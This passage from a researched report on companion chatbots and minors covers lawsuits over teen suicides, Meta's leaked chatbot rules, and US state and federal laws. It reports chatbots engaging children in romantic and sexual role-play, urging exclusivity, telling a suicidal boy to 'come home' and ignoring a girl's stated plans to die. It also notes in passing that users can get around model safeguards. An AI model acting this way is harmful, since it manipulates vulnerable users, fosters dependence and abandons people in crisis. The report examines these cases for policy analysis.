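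Setzer talked to several characters, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist, but mostly to two from *Game of Thrones*. He and one of these, Daenerys Targaryen, said they loved each other, and she asked him to "stay faithful" and ignore the "romantic or sexual interests of other women". The other, which he called his aunt, addressed him as "child" in a kissing scene. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love.

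Over the same months he withdrew to his bedroom, left the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Five days before he died, his parents took away his phone. He found the phone and messaged the Daenerys character, which urged him in their last exchange to "come home" to it.

Juliana Peralta, of Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and Wil Peralta, sued in September 2025. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes an honour-roll student who felt isolated when she started confiding in Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character. According to the lawsuit, she told the chatbot several times that she planned to kill herself, and it offered no help (The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children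 in the US* (2025)). According to CBS News, police found the app open at a "romantic" conversation, and her mother later discovered sexually explicit messages from chatbots. Her parents had monitored what she did online but had never heard of Character.AI.

Romance matters more in Setzer's case than in Peralta's. The most serious allegation about Peralta, that a child said she intended to die and the product did nothing, does not depend on romance. A chatbot that played a friend might also have made Setzer dependent, but it would have been less likely to ask him to avoid other partners.

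Neither family could easily show what would have happened without the app. Peralta's parents said she was already isolated, and a distressed child may both talk to chatbots more and be at greater risk of suicide. Setzer's decline began after he started using Character.AI, which supports his mother's claim, but the timing does not rule out other causes.

### The part sex played in the legal claims

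In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) called Character.AI a "deceptive and hypersexualized product" that its makers knowingly marketed to children. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Most of her claims, however, were ordinary consumer and injury claims, such as defective design, failure to warn and misleading trade practices.

One of Garcia's claims rested entirely on sexual role-play. A Florida statute makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for a viewer the person should know is under 16. Garcia argued that the defendants had broken this law and that doing so was itself negligence. Judge Anne Conway let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether typed descriptions of kissing count as simulated sexual activity, because neither side had argued the point properly.

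Sex played a smaller part in the product claims. Conway held that Character.AI is a product only for claims about the app's design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The alleged design faults included missing age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content. On this reasoning, the company could be liable for having no way to keep sexual content from a child, but not simply because the content was indecent.

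Conway dismissed Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, the claim that depended most on moral outrage. It requires "outrageous" conduct, and Garcia's complaint described the defendants' behaviour as going "beyond all possible bounds of decency". Conway's reasons were that Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and that the conduct was directed at Setzer when his mother was not present. These technical grounds don't imply that Conway found the chats acceptable.

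Outside the courtroom, Garcia and her lawyers compared the chatbots to adults who abuse children. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project said the sexual conversations "would constitute abuse if initiated by a human adult". Garcia (2025) told a Senate hearing that chatbots had "sexually groomed" her son. One of three further complaints filed in September 2025 directly accused the programmers of a design that would "abuse and molest children", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

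### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. Conway agreed that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But in May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage".

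Conway reasoned that speech has to express something. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games and social media, which both have constitutional protection, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count as expression. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI decide which posts are hateful.

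The free-speech group FIRE calls the court's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman highlights the words "at this stage", which left the defendants free to argue the point again with more evidence.

Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech matters most for adults. If it is, a state that wants to ban adults from romantic conversations with chatbots will need a strong justification, and distaste will not be enough. If it isn't, legislators have much more freedom. Conway never had to make a final ruling on this, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. The settlement terms do not appear to be public. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the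 court dismissed Garcia's case that October. No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

### Character.AI's limits and its bankruptcy

In November 2025, two months before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

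The limit covers friendly chats as well as romantic ones, as one would expect from a company worried about dependence or lawsuits. The families had complained that chatbots posed as therapists and ignored threats of suicide, and a ban on romance would have addressed neither problem. A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because the company doesn't have to detect flirting in millions of conversations. Adults kept open-ended chat, so the limit isn't evidence that the company objected to AI romance itself.

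After Character.AI settled with families, Kentucky sued it in January 2026, in the first case that a state had brought over harm from a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) notes that a month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies to ask for stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. These dangers also affect adults and do not depend on romance.

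Character.AI, valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also concedes in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. The lawsuits therefore contributed to its failure but were probably not the main cause.

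On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The sale needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Disney would separately pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

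Forty-two attorneys general had opposed the sale because it included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that the bidder was formed a day before making its original $10 million offer, and that the deal set no privacy limits on the bidder. Character.AI now says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data. That may not satisfy the attorneys general, who also wanted to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones points out that deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

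California's attorney general said that in some of the chats, characters "drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The phrase presents adults as targets of the chatbots and leaves out those who wanted such conversations. Still, the objection was about privacy, and adults who keep an AI partner secret have good reason to fear the sale of their messages.

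### Meta's leaked rules

Meta's chatbots came under scrutiny after Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (14 August 2025) revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of internal guidance on what the chatbots could say on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The guidance allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Its examples included describing an eight-year-old as a "work of art", according to The Decoder (2025).

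Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. The company therefore changed the text before the public had seen it, perhaps because it expected outrage or because someone senior had only then read the passages carefully.

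The document set out what Meta would tolerate from its chatbots. It did not record what they had said or how often, or identify any child who had been harmed. Politicians still reacted at once. The next day Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Mark Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records for a congressional investigation, and he later sponsored a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots. Senator Edward Markey called the rule "inexplicable — and unacceptable", although Meta had by then described it as an error, and again urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots.

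Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They said they were "uniformly revolted" by the apparent disregard for children's emotional well-being, and alarmed that chatbots were doing things that criminal laws in their jurisdictions seemed to prohibit.

Meta then announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers. Self-harm had not been central to the leak, so the company was probably also responding to wider worries about chatbots and suicide. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters but let them keep using its general assistant. Like Character.AI, Meta had moved from restricting certain content to withdrawing a whole kind of chatbot from minors, including characters that had nothing to do with romance.

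### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits, design characters and make money from users' engagement. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

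The commission's inquiry covered chatbots that act as friends or confidants as well as romantic ones, so it was more about dependence and safety than sex. The commission does not appear to have published findings or brought a case as a result. State attorneys general have moved faster. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that they have gone from making inquiries to enforcing the law, and several states have passed statutes on companion chatbots and minors.

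### Disgust at Meta's rules, or a judgment about grooming

Critics of Character.AI could point to deaths, though the cause was disputed, while critics of Meta condemned a sentence in a manual before anyone had shown that it had hurt a child. Some of Meta's critics expressed disgust, including the attorneys general who were "revolted" and the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who called the story "grim" and said the document contained "some really nasty stuff".

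The choice of passages also suggests that people weren't ranking them by likely injury alone. According to Global News, the same guidance let chatbots make false medical claims and give arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people. False medical information can injure people of any age, but Hawley's letter opened with the romantic exchanges and called the rest "other harmful content". Disgust could explain that order, but so could a belief that children need more protection than adults.

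People can also condemn something as grooming before anyone is injured. An adult who talks romantically to a child does wrong, and in many places commits a crime, even before any physical abuse, because such talk can prepare the child for it. Parents would object to a school handbook that let teachers flirt with pupils, even if no teacher had done so. The attorneys general expressed revulsion and cited their criminal laws in the same sentence, so they seem to have had both reactions.

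The comparison with grooming is weak in one respect, because a chatbot has no plan to meet the child, so any harm must come about in another way. A child might learn to see sexual attention from adults as normal, or become attached to a product whose maker profits from the time spent on it. Garcia alleged something like the second harm. Meta's document contains no evidence of either, though few parents would want to take the risk.

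Some of the anger was probably about the company's conduct. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it. Meta's staff had considered and approved rules on what its own product should say to children. People can be angry about that decision without feeling disgust or predicting a particular harm.

Most of the critics' disgust was probably directed at the sexualisation of children, which people condemn just as strongly when no AI is involved. Their demands are better evidence of what disgusted them than the words they used. The senators and attorneys general concentrated on children, and Meta's new limits applied only to teenagers. If the critics had objected mainly to AI romance itself, Meta's romantic chatbots for adults would have been an obvious next target.

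That disgust may still have made companies act sooner. Meta changed its rules before the leak was published and announced new limits for teenagers within weeks, whereas Character.AI took 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit to end open-ended chat for minors. But Meta only had to delete a few passages from a manual, at almost no expense, while Character.AI had to close its main product to a whole group of users.

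## State laws on companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI and Meta set their own limits for teenagers and could drop them. State legislatures have since made some limits mandatory, and by September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Most of these laws give minors extra protection, but they differ on whether a chatbot may play a child's girlfriend or boyfriend.

### What SB 243 covers

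California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, it can cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law exempts bots that only handle customer service or office tasks, video game characters that can't discuss sex or mental health, and simple voice assistants. It therefore covers relationships like Vera's with Claude.

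Some duties apply whatever the user's age. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it made.

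Other duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

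SB 243 does not bar chatbots from romance with minors. Summaries disagree on this point, but the text never mentions romance. A chatbot may tell a 13-year-old that it loves her and ask her to be faithful, as long as it shows the required reminders. The law also leaves most typed erotic role-play unrestricted, because its limit on explicit content covers only "visual material". The kissing scene in Sewell Setzer's chats would probably not have broken this law.

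Most of the detail in California's SB 243 concerns suicide, which fits the deaths that preceded the bill. The bill leaves out romance, so disgust at AI romance probably did not drive it.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

On the same day, the legislature's stricter bill, AB 1064, failed to become law. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, along with social scoring and some facial recognition. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The final version would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit interactions with a child.

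SB 243 requires reasonable precautions, so a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes produces harmful output. AB 1064 would have required that the chatbot not be foreseeably capable of producing such output at all. Users can often get around a language model's safeguards, so few companies could have been confident of complying.

Newsom wrote that he vetoed the bill because such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and because adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that technology groups had lobbied aggressively on both bills and that Newsom largely sided with them.

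In the same message, Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent". He was condemning chatbots that engage children sexually or encourage them to hurt themselves, not AI romance in general. He still vetoed the bill, so revulsion did not decide the outcome even in a case where few people would dispute it.

### Adam's Law

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They halted the effort after child-safety advocates and other groups criticised it, and the work returned to the legislature.

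State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced two bills in 2026. SB 300 would have extended the limit on sexual images to all sexually explicit material, and would have required companies to prevent such material rather than take reasonable measures to prevent it. It passed the Senate, but GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that it went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August. SB 300 probably had no purpose by then, because Padilla's other bill, SB 1119, deleted the passage that SB 300 would have amended.

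Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour when the user is a child, including "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". California's restriction on AI romance with minors therefore comes from SB 1119 rather than SB 243, and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

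The same list covers claiming to be conscious, claiming a special relationship with the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively. By default, the chatbot must not remember earlier conversations, and a child may use it for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

An operator that does not establish its users' ages must apply the protections for children to everyone, so adults who use such a service could also lose access to romantic chatbots.

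The ban on simulated romance was a late addition to SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, does not list it among the bill's provisions. A teachers' union wanted a ban on simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship with children". Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal centre, wanted California to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. The committee's staff suggested that Padilla consider aligning the two bills.

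Legislators added romance in August but did not ban simulated friendship or affection outright. Singling out romance could reflect disgust. However, the bans on claiming a special relationship and encouraging emotional reliance apply equally to a chatbot that plays a best friend, so the law as a whole looks more like an attempt to prevent dependence.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, and new California laws usually take effect on 1 January. The replacement duties start six months later, so until then neither law appears to limit sexual content for minors specifically. This is probably a drafting oversight.

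### How many states have acted

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (June 2026) reports that twelve states have companion chatbot laws but names only eleven. It lists Hawaii separately, as a state whose bill was awaiting the governor's signature. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted the same eleven that month. The twelfth may have been Tennessee, where a bill to protect minors had passed both houses by 20 May, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

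The number of states with companion chatbot laws reached twelve when Hawaii's law took effect. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington as of 1 September. Adam's Law and a second New York law came later, in states already on the list. A broader count could include New Hampshire, which has extended its child endangerment laws to chatbots that encourage sexually explicit conduct, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*.

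New York's first law took effect in November 2025, before California's. It requires disclosure and a suicide protocol but, like Rhode Island's law, imposes no heightened duties towards minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's much stricter second law on 28 October 2026, during her campaign for re-election. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the second law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a child. For example, the chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions or an actual relationship with the child, which rules out pretend friends as well as pretend boyfriends.

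Washington's law treats "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds" with a minor as a manipulative technique, according to a legal summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*. The same category includes asking a child to buy things to keep the relationship going. The law thus treats romance as a way to exploit a child's attachment, while another legislature might have treated it as a matter of decency.

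| Law | Sexual content with minors | Simulated romance with minors | Fostering emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025), Rhode Island | No heightened duty | No heightened duty | No heightened duty |
| California SB 243 | Bars images and telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Not barred | Not barred |
| Washington | Barred | Barred | Bars manipulative techniques |
| California SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Bars obscene and sexual abuse material | Barred | Barred |
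| New York (from January 2027) | Barred | Bars claims of emotions or a real relationship | Bars flattery and encouraging secrecy |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon | Generally barred | Varies | Generally barred |

The last row relies on overviews by Tobey and colleagues and by MultiState, and individual laws may be narrower than they suggest. For example, MultiState describes protections against "romantic interactions" as a common feature of these laws, but SB 243 has none.

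The laws differ in other ways. Oregon, like California under SB 243, lets people sue for $1,000 per violation. Oregon also expects companies to use clinical expertise when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Georgia and Washington include eating disorders in their crisis rules. Colorado bars chatbots from posing as dietitians or lawyers as well as therapists. Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska require reminders every three hours only for minors, while Iowa requires them for everyone.

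These twelve states passed laws while many others rejected them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had marked 38 bills on its own list as failed by 20 May. Of these, 21 would have restricted what the group calls manipulative features, such as techniques that foster attachment. Only two of the eight laws it listed as enacted restricted such features, and five of the other six protected minors only from "extreme harms". Until the summer, legislators were much more willing to act against the worst outcomes than against attachment itself, but California and New York changed that in the autumn.

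### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut went further than most states by using a test like the one Newsom had vetoed. SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 2 June 2026, forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. The list of interactions is broader than in the other states' laws and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Offering minors a chatbot that plays a therapist can therefore break the law even if the chatbot produces no sexual or romantic content.

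Suppose a company's filter stops all but one in ten thousand sexual replies to teenagers. Under SB 243, the company could argue that the filter was a reasonable measure. In Connecticut, a reply that got through might be evidence that the chatbot was capable of the forbidden interaction and that the company could have foreseen it. The company's safest response would be to exclude minors, as Newsom feared companies would do under AB 1064.

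Connecticut's SB 5 has a wide definition that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Other states, including California, base their definitions on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship. Connecticut requires reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, and its crisis rules also cover users who talk about harming other people.

Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives the act's start date as 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues give 2027. Different parts of the act may start at different times. Lamont described the act as a bipartisan measure to protect children and adults from digital-age harms, including young people's addiction to social media, and did not mention sexual morality in that description.

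### The reasons legislators gave

Governors, sponsors and supporters of the California and Connecticut measures spoke mostly of harm, which seven of the eight statements counted here mentioned. Four mentioned sexual content, and three mentioned manipulation or dependence. None appealed to marriage or traditional family life, though several mentioned parents' difficulties. The statements are two by Newsom, one by Lamont, one each by Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, a joint statement by the legislators who introduced Adam's Law, and two letters from the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group. The count is rough because one statement can give several reasons.

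Bauer-Kahan made the argument about injury most plainly. She compared chatbots to cribs and car seats, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), and complained that nobody had expected technology for children to be safe. Her argument is for product regulation and would apply equally to a chatbot that never mentioned love.

The text of Adam's Law emphasises manipulation more than these statements do. Seven of the fourteen behaviours it lists are ways to deceive children, sell to them or keep them attached. Three others concern health or violence, two sexual material, one romance and one evading parents' control. Legislators who were mainly disgusted by AI romance would probably have written a shorter list.

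The July analysis is similar. It reproduces ten kinds of incident that parents had reported to attorneys general. Three involved sex or romance, including chatbots that took on adult personas, pursued romances with children and told them to hide it. In others, chatbots encouraged eating disorders, drug use and violence. It also describes eight cases in which people allege that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence by a teenager or young adult, and mentions sexual conversations in two of them.

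Staff are also even-handed about AI intimacy. They quote researchers who list "opportunities for romantic or sexual exploration" among the benefits of companion chatbots, but who also warn that reliance on the chatbots may crowd out human relationships. Staff who found AI romance repellent would have had little reason to include the first passage.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), comes closer to a moral objection. It quotes at length from an essay by Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who later led the study of the Reddit forum. They worry that people who receive affection without having to give any may lose the ability to love others, and they imagine a neglected grandmother chatting with her grandson's digital double. This is a claim about harm, but it rests on an ideal of love. It is also a poor match for SB 300, which dealt with sexual material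 for minors and would not have affected cases like the grandmother's.

The coalition behind Adam's Law included the California Catholic Conference, the Los Angeles school district, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. OpenAI also supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Some of the coalition's members may object to AI romance at any age, and OpenAI presumably does not, but they could all support a law about children.

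California Family Council's *SB 300*, a scorecard from a Christian advocacy group, files the bill under "Child Exploitation" and describes companion chatbots as apps that simulate "friendship or romantic relationships". The group may also object to such apps on religious grounds, but the reason it gives legislators, preventing child exploitation, is one that secular voters share.

Politicians also have a tactical reason to talk about children. Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that his administration asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone. This exception helped Republican and Democratic states act. Because of it, legislators with wider objections to chatbots are better off writing laws about minors, so the emphasis on children does not prove that children were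 their only concern.

Sexual content is among the most common targets, even though it was not central to most of the cases that committee staff described. Disgust could help explain this, but there are simpler explanations. Legislators can borrow existing legal definitions of sexual material, whereas they have to invent one for emotional dependence. American courts also already let states keep some sexual material from minors. Adam's Law uses the term "obscene matter", which does bring in a test of offensiveness, since obscenity in American law depends partly on whether material is patently offensive by community standards. But that test is decades old and was not devised for AI.

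### Objections from industry and on grounds of free speech

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that California legislators were adding to SB 243 before anyone knew whether it worked. It also said the two laws would impose overlapping duties, such as different rules on reminders. Legislators removed much of the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties towards minors. They did not answer the objection that SB 243 was untested, though a legislator could reasonably reply that people might die while the state waited for evidence.

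TechNet also warned that the rules would deprive young people of useful tools. Because California's definition covers general assistants, the two-hour daily limit could apply to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork. Parents can lift the limit only if they have linked their account to the child's, so a teenager whose parents take no interest would remain subject to it. OpenAI nevertheless said the law combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

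Vague wording is a harder problem. After business groups objected to a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, legislators replaced it with a ban on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is hardly more precise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that isn't sure what is prohibited may make its chatbot cold to every child, and a lonely 15-year-old might then feel as rejected as the young woman whose DeepSeek companion turned her away.

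The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the rule on flattery could lead to censorship and violate the First Amendment. Committee staff replied that an AI has no right to free speech. They cited the law professor Cass Sunstein's view that the First Amendment lets the government stop an AI that acts without human direction. But they also quoted his warning that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. Those could include the rights of teenagers who want to read a chatbot's replies.

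The staff added that the bill mostly covered "abhorrent content" that a human adult would probably face criminal or civil liability for saying to a child. This is a good defence of the rules on sexual material and encouragement of suicide, and a fair defence of the rule on romance. It does not work for the rules on flattery and emotional reliance, because an aunt who praises her nephew too much and tells him to confide in her breaks no law.

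They also relied on the Setzer case, writing that Judge Conway had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, although she had left the question open. The analysis cites no challenge to SB 243. Companies may have had little reason to bring one, since SB 243 requires only modest precautions. The New York law and Adam's Law require much more, and their main duties do not begin until 2027.

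## Minimum ages and age checks

Most state laws let minors use companion chatbots but limit what the chatbots may say to them. The main federal bill would ban minors from using companion chatbots. Adults would then have to prove their age, because companies can't exclude every minor otherwise.

A limit on content for minors can work without checking every user's age. California's SB 243 protects users whom the operator knows to be minors, which it may learn from what a user says or from other signals. AVPA (2026), a trade association for companies that sell age checks, found in February that no state yet required everyone to prove their age for general access to AI. A ban on minors is harder to enforce without such checks, because a company cannot tell a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 from a real 30-year-old until it has checked them both.

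Strict content limits can also lead companies to check every user's age. Adam's Law treats users of unknown age as children, so a company that wants to offer romance to adults in California will have to find out which users are adults.

### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which Hawley introduced in October 2025. Twenty senators from both parties had put their names to it by May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April. Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote.

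The committee also rewrote the bill to require an account and an age check only for "AI companions", rather than for every AI chatbot as in the original. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two conditions. It may persistently suggest affection for the user or take part in conversations in which the user discloses emotions. Or it may keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity".

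The definition mentions neither sex nor romance, so it covers a chatbot that acts as a best friend. It may also cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. A user who tells it about a miserable day has made an emotional disclosure, and a court would have to decide whether a sympathetic reply simulates emotional interaction. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots* reports that civil liberties groups feared the bill would keep children from using chatbots for homework. The narrower text partly addresses that concern, but a cautious company might still exclude minors from an ordinary assistant.

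The bill would require companies to freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, 180 days after enactment. Adults could unfreeze their accounts by proving their age, and new users would have to do the same before starting. Companies could accept a government identity document, or age information from a bank, app store or device account if it derives from a verified document. They could also use any other commercially reasonable method that can establish adulthood "with reasonable certainty", which might include face estimation. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would have to repeat the checks periodically.

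Anyone the check identified as a minor would lose access to companions, even with a parent's permission. A company that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original. The bill would also create criminal offences, with fines of the same size, for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves. These offences would apply to all chatbots.

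The bill sets no penalty for wrongly shutting out an adult, so a company unsure of a user's age would be safer refusing access. The digital rights group EFF points out that users would have no right to appeal a mistaken age estimate. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) adds that minors would lose companions they use as tutors or to practise social skills. ITIF is a think tank with funding from technology companies, but its point about tutors follows from the bill's text, since a tutor with a friendly persona could meet the definition of an AI companion.

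The senators give grooming, addiction, self-harm and sexually explicit content as their reasons. They assert these dangers in the bill's findings without citing research, though the deaths and lawsuits were well known by then. The bill shows little sign of disgust at AI romance itself, since it treats friendship and romance with an AI alike and lets verified adults have either.

The GUARD Act is not law. It has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026 and does not appear to have had a floor vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

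### Senator Husted's bill and its rivals

Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* in July 2026, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bill would instead let minors use companion chatbots but require companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbots from simulating a romantic relationship with a minor, creating emotional dependency, or leading a minor to see the chatbot as an "emotional partner".

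A 15-year-old could therefore have a chatbot friend, but it would have to remind her every hour that it isn't human, suggest a break every 90 minutes and forget earlier conversations. Her parents would be notified if she expressed suicidal thoughts. The bill would bar minors only from therapy chatbots, unless a licensed professional supervised their use. Husted and Kim appear to consider an unsupervised AI therapist more dangerous for a teenager than an AI friend, whereas the GUARD Act would ban both for minors.

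Under their bill, users would give their age and date of birth when they signed up, without having to prove either. Adults would give up less privacy than under the GUARD Act, but a teenager could get round the protections by lying about their birthday.

In the bill, the phrase "with a minor user" limits the words on romance but not "creating emotional dependency," so a literal reading could extend the dependency wording to adults. The senators probably did not intend that reading, since the bill's stated purpose is to protect minors.

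Other bills in Congress rely more on parents and disclosure. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require parental consent before a minor could open an account (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and age verification for online pornography (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*). The Senate prefers a different package, and neither has become law.

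### Australia and Europe

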